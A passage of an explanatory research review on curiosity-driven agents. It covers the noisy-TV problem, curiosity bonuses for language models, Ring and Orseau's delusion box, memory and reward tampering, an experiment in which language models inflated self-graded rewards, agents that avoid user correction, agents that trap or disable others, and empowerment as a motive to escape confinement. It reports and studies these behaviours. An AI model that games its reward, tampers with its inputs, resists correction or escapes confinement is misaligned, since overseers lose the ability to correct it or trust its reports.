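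One-step learning progress can be an unreliable reward. If a network always moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward what it has just seen, its error on that observation falls by a tenth, whether the observation was a pattern or noise. If the agent measures progress on the same observation it trained on, a noisy screen will keep rewarding it for progress that doesn't help it predict the next picture. Csaky's formula avoids this because it compares two versions of the model on experience that came after both.

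In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues note that, besides noise, prediction errors can persist because the model is too limited to represent the truth or because training fails to find the best available model. An agent with a weak predictor can therefore get stuck on a bunch of keys, just as it can on a noisy television. Pathak and colleagues imagine a robot that keeps playing with a bunch of keys because it can't work out where each key will land.

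### How far did the early remedies work?

Pathak and colleagues showed the advantage of disagreement in a small test with handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After training, prediction error gave a higher reward for the 1s, whereas disagreement gave almost no reward for either. The ensemble also beat prediction error in a maze with a switchable television, but the two did about equally well without the television.

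The drawback is that several models take more memory and computation than one. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single forward model. Plan2Explore reduces the computation needed by using small models that predict a compressed summary of the image.

Random network distillation solves less of the noise problem than its design suggests. Its target network always gives the same output for the same image, so an agent would soon stop being rewarded for watching a television with a few channels. But a screen of white noise never shows the same image twice, so the agent can keep being rewarded for watching it.

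Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, rewarded the novelty of an error instead of its size. Their system keeps a memory of its past prediction errors and tries to reconstruct each new one from it. The reward is

r = ‖q̃ − q‖,

where q combines the current error with similar ones from the same episode, and q̃ is the reconstruction. The system may be unable to predict noise, but it can learn to reproduce the errors that noise causes, and the reward then falls.

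The memory was tested in a maze where the agent could watch white noise at any time. Adding the memory to random network distillation improved the average result by about 25%, to 0.9 out of a possible 1. An agent with no curiosity reached 0.85, and every other curious agent in the test, including one with an ensemble, did no better than that. The memory evidently helped against the distraction, but curiosity itself added very little in this maze.

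### The methods of 2025 and 2026

The early methods are now used mainly as baselines, although some of their successors still use the ensemble. Newer rewards are meant to estimate how much of an error more data could remove. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatoric, and notes that rewards that mix the two may never fade.

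*Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. It trains a second network, g, to predict how large the error would have been before the model's latest update. The reward is

r = g(x, a) − log(current mean squared error on x′).

On pure noise, the expected error is about the same before and after the update, so the two cancel on average. The paper proves that, if the noise follows a bell curve and some further conditions hold, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

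One of its tests used a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observations with random numbers. The table gives the share of the car's possible states that each agent visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
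| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The new method lost the least, but the ensemble explored more when there was no noise. Even with noise, the 6-point gap between them is small, given that there were only five runs and the new method's results had a standard deviation of almost 15 points. The failure of inverse-dynamics features is much clearer, and one would expect it because the agent triggers the noise itself.

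The evidence from larger environments is somewhat stronger. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle brought up random photographs, more than any other method both times. It also did best in four of six Atari comparisons. In *Space Invaders*, noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had been strongest without noise fell to zero.

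Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, estimate the noise directly. A second network, the critic, learns how large the model's error on each transition will be once training has done all it can. The reward is the current error minus this estimate,

r = e(x, a) − c(x, a).

Prediction-error reward is the special case where c is always zero. The critic can learn quickly because it judges how hard something is to predict without having to predict it. In the experiment, its estimate for noise was within 5% of the correct value after 400 of 35,000 steps.

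The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Half the squares each showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table shows the model's average error on the fixed patterns at the end of training, so lower is better.

| How the agent explored | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the patterns | 6.84 |
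| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent so much time among the random patterns that its model ended up no better than one that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel, which would have an error of 7.07. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress was less affected, but it still did worse than an agent that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the difficulty of judging progress reliably from a single observation. Another reason may be that the agent was rewarded for progress on the same observation its model had just been trained on.

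The critic reduced the error by about a fifth compared with random movement, a useful but modest gain. Random movement already works well here because the grid has no walls, so an agent that wanders is bound to reach the learnable half.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, kept the ensemble of Plan2Explore and corrected a different fault. Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined plan separately, so a plan can earn full reward many times for investigating the same uncertainty. Their reward for a step is

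r = log(D + N − E),

where D is the ensemble's disagreement at that step, N is an estimate of the noise, and E is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. This approximates the information gain of a whole plan, as the ideal agent's formula does.

The comparison covered seven rewards on twelve tasks. In three gridworld tasks with noise that depended on the agent's actions, only the new method and Plan2Explore kept succeeding, and the new method did better on all three. Success fell to almost zero with the other five rewards, including random network distillation and error in inverse-dynamics features. Another of the five multiplied the ensemble's reward by a bonus for variety within an episode, so including an ensemble is not enough by itself to handle this noise.

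Other methods sometimes did better than the new one. In one maze without noise, an agent that simply sought varied observations had about twice as many successes. In a puzzle with noise, the multiplied reward did better, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent visited every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes a reward that subtracts a penalty for irreducible noise, unless the noisy state soon leads somewhere informative. An agent with this reward would avoid noisy televisions, whereas an ideal information-seeking agent would be indifferent to them.

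It is hard to name a single best method because Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of their comparison, and Joseph and colleagues did not test a learning-progress reward. An ensemble that plans ahead has the broadest evidence behind it, while the newer learning-progress methods need fewer models. In simulated worlds of this size, the fixation on noise now looks like an avoidable design error. It is less clear whether the estimates would stay reliable in the more varied real world, but robots are starting to use them. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a world model's curiosity signal helps guide a robot toward experiences that will improve its vision model.

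### Curiosity bonuses for language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also added curiosity to the training of language models. To train a model to reason, developers commonly let it write several answers to a problem and reward the correct ones. The model may then settle on a few familiar approaches and stop trying others. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) cites evidence that answers become less diverse during training. A curiosity bonus is meant to keep the model trying alternatives.

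These bonuses measure novelty in several ways. *CDE* (2025) uses perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words it wrote. This is a prediction-error reward applied to the model's own answer. According to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), *CDE* also uses the variance among several critics, networks that estimate how much reward an answer will earn, which is much closer to ensemble disagreement. *Count Counts* (2025) bases its bonus on how often the model has been in similar situations, and *ExTra* (2026) compares a numerical summary of each answer's meaning with those of earlier answers to the same problem.

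A perplexity bonus recreates the problem of the television with a remote control, because a language model can produce noise at any time, and a string of random words is always improbable. *CDE* warns that an unlimited bonus might encourage improbable answers that are poor or wrong, which it calls reward hacking. It therefore limits the bonus to a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. If a wrong answer scores zero, the limit is also zero, so gibberish earns no bonus.

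The other methods have their own safeguards. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards unlikely reasoning steps but adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable words can't dominate the score. *Count Counts* discards isolated spikes in the bonus and ignores irrelevant material, such as computer code in a mathematics problem that the model can't run. It also scales the bonus down so that the model doesn't explore aimlessly and get fewer answers right.

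*ExTra* has the strictest rule and rewards novelty only when the answer is correct. This removes the incentive to produce varied wrong answers, but it can't entirely rule out empty variety among correct ones. A model might still earn some bonus by reaching the same result through a pointless detour, if the detour changes the numerical summary enough.

With these safeguards, curiosity serves a task that someone else has set and is no longer the model's goal. The model mostly learns which of its own answers work, not what its surroundings are like. Evidence about agents driven by curiosity alone still comes mainly from games, mazes and simulated robots. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* describes something closer to curiosity about the outside world, though it uses uncertainty as a trigger instead of a reward. When its agent is unsure how an unfamiliar phone app works,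 it looks up information and writes itself a reference card.

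## Would a knowledge-seeking agent feed itself false observations?

A delusion box lets an agent choose what it sees. Orseau and the AI researcher Mark Ring introduced the box in 2011 to find out which kinds of agent would use one. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they argue that three of the four kinds they studied would fool themselves, and that only the knowledge-seeking agent would not do so habitually.

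### The box and the four agents

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment is the ordinary world, and the delusion box sits between it and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program, d, for the box. The inner environment returns an observation, o_in, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

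o = d(o_in).

At first, the program d leaves observations unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that alters some observations, or with one that ignores the world and always shows the same picture. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment can't read d, and that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box exists.

The four agents plan in the same way and differ in what they value:

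| Agent | What it values | When this counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives as part of each observation | Every step up to a horizon |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match a goal | Once, with the value halved for each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Every step up to a horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history of observations that had a low prior probability | At a single step, a fixed distance ahead |

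### Why three of them use it

Let P be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P per step, because a working box can show the maximum reward of 1 every time. If it doesn't, it expects at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously allows it a perfect score in any world without a box. Using the box is better once

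P > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.5 the threshold is 0.67, and for r = 0.9 it is 0.91. An agent that already does well has less to gain, so it needs to be more confident before switching. These thresholds are upper limits. An agent that expects the same honest reward r whether or not there is a box should switch as soon as P exceeds r (0.5 or 0.9 here).

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Suppose the box could display a convincing version of the goal in three steps, while reaching the real goal takes eight. The fake is worth at least P/2³ and the real goal 1/2⁸, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/32, or about 3%. The box has no advantage if the agent can reach the real goal just as quickly.

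The argument for the prediction-seeking agent depends on how many mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes roughly log₂(1/p) mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability p. Suppose all the worlds with a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/1,000, while the true world has a prior of 2^(−500). The agent needs about 10 mistakes to conclude that there is a box, but it might need 500 to learn to predict the world behind it. Long before it makes that many, it can set the box to show a constant picture, which it can predict without further mistakes.

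Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's behaviour to drug use, although this agent can still reason. It can also still see the world, because it only has to falsify the part of the observation that contains the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they would otherwise see, so they blind themselves.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting

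The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all worlds consistent with its history h. The agent does better as it rules out more worlds. If it writes its own observations, every world with a working box is consistent with them, so ρ(h) can't fall below the combined weight of those worlds. With the figures above, the agent could reduce ρ(h) to 1/1,000 by using the box, but it could reduce ρ(h) to close to 2^(−500) by studying the inner environment, which it can't do while using the box.

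Orseau put the idea more simply in the interview with Muehlhauser, saying that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would be adding. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

The claim is only that the agent will not *consistently* use the box in a way that hides the inner environment. An agent that is unsure whether the box works can learn something by trying it. If it considers the two possibilities equally likely and tells the box to show a symbol that never occurs in the inner environment, it learns 1 bit from the result. It learns nothing by repeating the test. The agent also loses no information by using a program that swaps 0s and 1s, since it can swap them back.

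Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support most of them with "arguments" instead of proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) points out that the arguments for the other three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. The statement about knowledge-seeking concerns an optimal agent that knows the true environment when it plans and uses the prior only to score its history. Ring and Orseau expected an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they did not prove it.

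The argument also assumes that the agent can predict what its own program will output. An ideal agent can do this for any program it gives the box, but a real one can't. A neural network might keep failing to predict the output of a pseudorandom number generator that it started itself, because it can't find the rule the numbers follow.

### A box with real randomness

The knowledge-seeking agent in this argument is an early type of entropy-seeking agent, and it considers only deterministic worlds. If the box can instead use a physical source of randomness to replace every observation with four fair coin tosses, the agent does not choose how the coins land. Each new observation then rules out most of the remaining possible worlds and cuts ρ(h) to a sixteenth of its previous value, so ρ(h) no longer has a positive lower bound.

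If nothing in the inner environment is as unpredictable as the coins, the agent will use the box all the time, just as it always pulled lever B. Orseau accepted in the interview that one could well call an agent's addiction to noise "self-delusion".

The information-seeking agent gains nothing from coins it knows to be fair. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, also covers less extreme uses of the box. It states that no processing of a signal, random or not, can increase the information the signal carries about its source. For example, if the box reverses lever A's bit one time in ten, the agent's first look gives it 0.53 bits instead of 1. Altering its observations can teach the agent only how the box itself works.

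This argument is better than the original, but it depends on two conditions. First, the inner environment must be unable to react to the box, as Ring and Orseau assume. Otherwise a person might tell the agent a secret only while the box was on, and using the box would then be informative. Second, there must be something left to learn. Once the agent expects no further information from the world, it has no reason, under the theory, to avoid a constant picture.

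### False memories

The delusion box changes observations before they reach the agent. A real agent also has to store them in memory, which is a physical part of the world that something else could alter. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring studied what happens when the environment can rewrite an agent's memory.

An agent with a fixed rule for choosing actions can detect some forgeries by working out what it would have done after each recorded observation and comparing this with the recorded actions. Any mismatch proves that the record is false. But the environment can avoid a mismatch by deleting the most recent part of the record and changing the last remaining observation, because the agent would still have taken all the actions left on record. Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can keep doing this indefinitely, whatever rule the agent follows. A knowledge-seeking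 agent in such an environment would keep relearning things without noticing.

With a reliable clock, the agent could tell that steps were missing, but the environment could still replace the whole record with an invented one of the right length. To do this undetected, the environment has to predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can fool prediction-seeking and reward-seeking agents without limit, because these agents can settle into predictable behaviour, but that an environment can fool a knowledge-seeking agent only a finite number of times. If the knowledge-seeking agent's actions became predictable, an environment could have a feature that appeared only after an action the agent was never going to take. That would contradict Orseau's earlier proof that the agent eventually learns to tell such environments apart.

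This is again a statement and not a theorem. Orseau and Ring note that they have not ruled out a forgery made by systematically transforming the true record. A finite number could also be very large, and a single forgery could do a lot of damage. Their analysis covers deception by the environment, so it leaves open whether an agent would choose to edit its own memory.

### Learning the same thing ten times

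Suppose an agent can erase parts of its memory. It looks at the lever, learns the bit, erases it, and repeats this until it has learned the same bit ten times. If its reward is the sum of the information gained at each look, it earns 10 bits. If its reward compares what it knows at the end with what it knew at the start, it earns 1 bit. Only the first rule rewards the nine repetitions, which gives the agent a reason to forget.

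The sum is too high because it includes the gains but not the losses. If the reward is the drop in entropy, with rises counted as negative, each of the nine erasures subtracts 1 bit, and the total is 10 − 9 = 1 bit.

KL divergence is never negative, so it can't correct the sum in this way. When an agent goes from even odds to being 99% sure of the bit, the divergence is 0.92 bits. If it then erases what it learned and returns to even odds, the divergence is 2.3 bits. An agent rewarded for every change of belief, whatever the cause, would therefore get more reward for forgetting than for learning.

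The ideal information-seeking agent has no such incentive, because its formula scores the whole sequence of observations together. Ten identical readings of the lever contain 1 bit in total. However, the formula assumes that the agent never loses any of its history. Ring and Orseau's version also lacks this incentive, because its utility counts at only one future step and repeated learning before then earns nothing extra.

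Working systems are more exposed because they usually add up rewards step by step. If an agent rewarded by random network distillation could reset the network that learns, everything would count as new again. The agents in the games and mazes had no action that did this, but neural networks can also forget without a reset when new training overwrites old. An agent might then keep earning reward by walking back and forth between two rooms, forgetting each while it learned the other.

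### Tampering with beliefs

A reward that compares final with initial knowledge stops an agent from gaining reward by forgetting, but the agent could still make itself more certain without evidence. Suppose it never looks at the lever and writes into its memory that it is 95% sure the bit is 1. Its entropy falls by 0.71 bits, and a program that measures knowledge by entropy would reward it.

The edit looks much worse when judged by the agent's earlier beliefs. Those beliefs give the bit an even chance of being 0, in which case the edited memory would be badly wrong. If the score is the log₂ of the probability assigned to the true value, the agent expects the edit to lower its score by 1.2 bits. An agent that values accuracy and judges its future beliefs by its present ones therefore has no reason to make the edit.

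Hibbard proposed a more general defence along these lines. An agent first learns a model of its environment, and its utility then depends on the state of the world according to that model, not directly on what it observes. In one of his two examples, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the other correctly half the time, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box to overwrite its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

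Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would do the opposite in the same world. Its utility depends on predicting its own input, so it could overwrite the input and score 1 every time, whereas Hibbard's agent has to predict the switch.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. The designer must also describe in advance which part of the world matters, and the agent's model must turn out to contain something that fits the description. In a deterministic world, the agent has no further use for observations once its model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the approach requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying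 to dry its hair.

Hibbard's proposal is harder to apply to a knowledge-seeking agent. A designer can tie an ordinary agent's utility to something in the world, such as the switch, but a knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on its own beliefs, which it might tamper with.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) considered two designs for an agent that can alter the model that produces its beliefs. Both designs judge future events with the agent's current model. In the first, the agent also takes into account that a different model would lead it to choose different actions later. This can give it a reason to protect its current model from change, including change from further training, which would be awkward in an agent that is supposed to learn. In the second, the agent plans as if its model will stay the same, and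 it has no reason to alter or protect it.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) draw a similar distinction in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* for anything that might corrupt how an agent chooses actions. This distinction suggests a trade-off in the forgetting example. An agent that plans as if its memory will stay intact expects no gain from erasing it, but it also won't take precautions against losing it.

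### Tampering with the reward itself

An agent might also change the code that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that is supposed to collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks instead, but the user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them. The agent can also reach the reward function's settings and change them itself.

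An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives sets both rocks and diamonds to give reward, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no reason to do this. If it foresees that a correction from the user would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it lets the user correct it and collects diamonds.

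In a related result, Hibbard proved that an agent will not change its own utility function if it evaluates the change with its current one. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The result applies to any utility function of the kind he considers, so an ideal agent that values knowledge would have no reason to replace that goal with an easier one.

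Most working curious agents are instead trained by reinforcement learning to increase a number that is supposed to measure learning. If such an agent could overwrite the stored number, it would be in the same position as the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, even though its reward is generated internally. This is an inference from the analysis by Everitt and colleagues, who leave the instrumental goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work.

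### Experiments on wireheading

Africa and Ting ran an experiment in which language models graded their own work and so controlled their own reward. They prove that if one action, such as giving oneself top marks, always produces the maximum reward, and honest work always earns less on average, the best policy is to choose that action every time.

The test of this prediction used two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three tasks. When the models' grades for their own work served as the reward, they were about 0.92 too high for summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only about 0.20 too high for judging whether a film review was positive. A second group of models also graded themselves but received their reward from an outside measure, and their grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came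 from control over the reward. One model kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and wirehead at the same time.

None of these models received a reward for learning, and none could alter its observations or memory, so the experiment doesn't test Ring and Orseau's claim about knowledge-seeking agents. It is more relevant to how a developer might measure learning. If a model's reward were its own report of how much it had learned, the proof would apply directly, and the model would do best to report the maximum whether or not it had learned anything. A test of its predictions on new data would be harder to cheat, as long as the model couldn't influence the test.

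Metoyer's experiment with resettable needs comes closer to curiosity, since one of the needs was for unfamiliar views. Metoyer worked out the best policy for three settings, and in each, that policy used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal within 13 steps. All 80 trained agents tampered, and nearly all failed the task. A resettable measure of novelty might disrupt training in the same way, but the reward also covered other needs, so the experiment can't show what an agent driven by curiosity alone would do.

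## Does a drive to learn become a drive to control what is observed?

An agent can change what it will observe without touching its sensors or memory. It can set up an experiment that answers a question, create something new to look at, or stop things from changing so that it always knows what it will see. Rewards for information gain mainly encourage experiments. Rewards for prediction error or learning progress can also encourage the agent to create new things to observe. Intrinsic rewards for familiar or predictable observations, which are not rewards for learning, encourage it to stop things from changing.

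### Control as a way to learn

Suppose an agent knows that one of two switches works a lamp, but not which one. It learns nothing by watching the lamp while nobody touches the switches, but it gains 1 bit by flipping one of them. An information-seeking agent therefore has to interfere with its surroundings, as any experimenter does.

The agent can also have a reason to stop others from interfering. Suppose that, one time in four, somebody with a separate control reverses the lamp just as the agent flips a switch. A single flip then gives the agent only 0.19 bits of information. It could still learn which switch works the lamp by flipping many times, but if it locks the door first, one flip is enough. Once it has learned this, it no longer has a reason to keep the door locked.

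### Puzzles the agent sets itself

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) found that curious agents created novel situations for themselves. The agents played *Tetris* with a reward based either on errors in inverse-dynamics features or on random network distillation. They built a growing variety of block patterns instead of clearing rows, so their scores got worse over time. In simulations of a humanoid robot, the same rewards led it to jump off a cliff and to roll around on a treadmill, so it fell often and in varied ways.

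A computer would be a more convenient source of novelty, but not for an ideal Bayesian agent, which can work out what any program it chooses will print, just as it could predict the delusion box's output. The agent could learn only whether the computer works properly.

A bounded learner can't do every calculation in advance. Suppose it is a neural network that begins by giving each binary digit a probability of 1/2, and it runs a program that repeats a pattern of 20 digits. Each digit brings 1 bit of surprise at first, and almost none once the network has learned the pattern. If the network learned the whole pattern in one update, a stretch of 100 digits would earn it 100 bits under Csaky's version of learning progress. The agent could then switch to another of the million or so patterns of that length, collecting reward for working out things that already followed from programs it had chosen.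 An agent rewarded for prediction error would earn more reward from a pseudorandom generator that it could never learn to predict.

An agent may run out of easy puzzles. A network that has seen enough repeating patterns might learn to look for repetition in general, and it would then need harder problems to keep improving. Mathematics is similar, in that theorems follow from axioms the mathematician already accepts. Csaky expects agents driven by learning progress to take up mathematics and physics. But the reward depends only on how much the learner improves, so it could favour a long series of arbitrary puzzles over a theorem that anyone else would care about. Such puzzles might also take fewer resources than studying the world, since they need little sensing or movement.

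### A reward for familiar sights

Berseth and colleagues designed their own agent, SMiRL, to do the opposite of seeking novelty. Its reward is

r = log p(s),

where s is the state it has just reached and p is a model fitted to the states it has visited so far in the same episode. If the agent has spent nine of its last ten steps in one state and one step in another, returning to the first scores −0.15 bits and returning to the second −3.3 bits. Because p changes with experience, the agent can also benefit from going through something unfamiliar to reach a place where it can settle.

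This simple reward produced some skilful behaviour. In *Tetris*, where new blocks keep falling whatever the player does, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In the shooting game *Doom*, the agent learned to dodge fireballs, and the humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff.

In another test, enemies chased the agent through a maze with a safe room at the far end, where very little happened. The doors leading there moved between episodes, so the agent had to tolerate some surprise while it searched for them. With only its original reward, it didn't explore enough to reach the room. It succeeded when Berseth and colleagues added a novelty bonus for states it had seldom visited.

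The results depend on the world being unstable. Berseth and colleagues estimated that, compared with random play, SMiRL lowered the entropy of the states visited in *Tetris* by 11.9, while novelty-seeking raised it by 1.5, which was within the margin of error. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, SMiRL lowered entropy by 2.9 and novelty-seeking raised it by 17.2. The researchers expected their agent to do badly in most Atari games, where little changes unless the player acts.

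### The dark room

The philosophical version of this problem concerns people. Predictive processing theories hold that the mind's core aim is to minimise its prediction errors. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why such a mind would ever leave a dark, silent and empty room. Hunger doesn't explain it, because someone in the room could accurately predict that they would get hungrier and then die.

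Active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as one process of minimising an upper bound on surprise, offers two replies. One is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's sensations, H[S], from their entropy given its model of the world, H[S|m]. A person's model includes expectations of food and water, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in one. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, explain that some of these expectations are innate, while others come from habit or other people.

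Sun and Firestone object that if people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, the theory could explain anything, and no behaviour could count against it. The objection matters less to an engineer, who can give an artificial agent the expectation of being somewhere else. But that amounts to giving the agent a goal, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes such expectations as a way of encoding extrinsic value.

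The other reply is that leaving the room can reduce surprise in the long run. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent which plans far enough ahead minimises a quantity that includes a reward for information gain, so it would explore even though its prediction errors rose for a while. They say this reward follows from the mathematics and isn't an ad hoc addition, though they note that the quantity has several forms.

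An active inference agent's behavior depends on which terms its objective includes. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* shows that one of the terms in use is identical to the information gain of knowledge-seeking agents, and that a 2015 formulation leaves it out. An agent with this term leaves the dark room to learn, as a knowledge-seeking agent would. Once it had nothing more to learn outside, it might well go back, unless its built-in expectations kept it away.

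### Finding moving objects and stopping them

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated world with an empty "dark room" and a busy room, where coloured dots moved about until the agent tagged them, which stopped them permanently. The agent saw only a small area around itself. An agent trained with SMiRL, which rewards avoiding surprise, often stayed in the empty room because dots it couldn't see didn't surprise it.

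To prevent this, Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded agents according to their beliefs about the whole world, including objects out of view. Let q be the agent's current belief about where everything is, q̄ the average of its beliefs so far in the episode, and p what it expected just before its latest observation. The main rewards were:

- **Certainty:** −H(q), which is highest when the agent knows the current state.
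- **Niche creation:** the average of log q̄ under q, which is highest when the agent is sure of the state and the state stays the same.
- **IC2:** −KL(q ‖ q̄), which equals niche creation plus a bonus for being uncertain at the moment.
- **State information:** KL(q ‖ p), which measures how much the agent has just found out about the current state.

State information differs from the information gain of knowledge-seeking agents, which is about the rules of the world. Someone who tosses a coin they know is fair learns which side is up but nothing about the rules. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for state information may cause chaotic events to find out how they end. Even an ideal Bayesian with this reward could therefore manufacture novelty.

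Suppose a ball jumps to one of four places at random at every step, and the agent knows that it does. The agent can ignore the ball, watch it or stop it. The long-run rewards, in bits per step, are:

| Reward | Ignore | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State information | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| SMiRL, applied to what the agent sees | 0 | −2 | 0 |
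| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus state information | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Niche creation is the only one of these rewards for which stopping the ball is better than both alternatives.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in the two rooms, in a 3D room with a bouncing box, and in a *Doom* arena where the agent could turn and shoot at approaching monsters. Agents rewarded for state information found the moving objects and watched them, but mostly left them alone. In the arena, such an agent turned until it saw a monster nearby, then kept the camera on it.

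The agents rewarded with either IC2 or the sum of niche creation and state information gained the most control. The IC2 agent tended to walk up to the box and freeze it. With the combined reward, the agent usually pinned the box against a wall and let it bounce back and forth. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement still gave the agent some information, which fits the table, where watching and stopping tie. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start and then kept facing the area it had cleared.

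The IC2 agent would earn just as much reward by ignoring the ball, so the ball example doesn't explain why it went looking for things to stop. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute this search to the bonus for uncertainty, which encourages exploration.

They introduce their approach with the idea that reducing the entropy of an agent's beliefs is enough to make it both gather information and take control. Their analysis and results support a narrower claim. Agents rewarded for reducing their uncertainty sought out moving objects, but they reliably held them still only when the reward also favoured beliefs that stayed the same. The search also depended on earlier data, collected by a separate exploration policy rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble, from which the world model could learn that moving objects existed. The evidence comes from only three training runs per method in small simulated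 worlds.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn against using the niche-based rewards carelessly. Several robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. Without safeguards, a robot might also trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

### Measuring control

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as a channel capacity, the greatest amount of information that can pass through a communication channel. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions to its later observations. For a sequence of k actions starting in state s, the empowerment is

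E(s) = max I(A; O | s).

A is the sequence of actions and O is the observation that follows it. I is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the observation provides about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action sequence.

Suppose an agent has a panel with four buttons. If each button lights a different lamp, the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons light a red lamp and the other two light a green one, it is 1 bit. If the lamps come on at random regardless of which button the agent presses, it is zero, even though the lamps are as unpredictable as possible. Noise does not always reduce empowerment to zero. If there are two buttons, each with its own lamp, and the wrong lamp comes on one time in ten, the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits.

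An agent's empowerment usually rises when it is calculated over more moves. An agent that makes two moves on an open grid, each in one of four directions, can end up on any of nine squares, which gives it 3.2 bits of empowerment. If it is locked in a cell the size of one square, it has none. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a direct reason to escape confinement and to avoid being confined again.

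Control and learning can each occur without the other. An agent that already knows what the four buttons do has 2 bits of empowerment but nothing to learn from pressing them. An agent may also learn a great deal by looking through a fixed telescope without influencing what it sees. Csaky proposes that learning progress and useful control tend to rise together in agents with limited resources, but allows for exceptions of both kinds and has not yet tested the idea.

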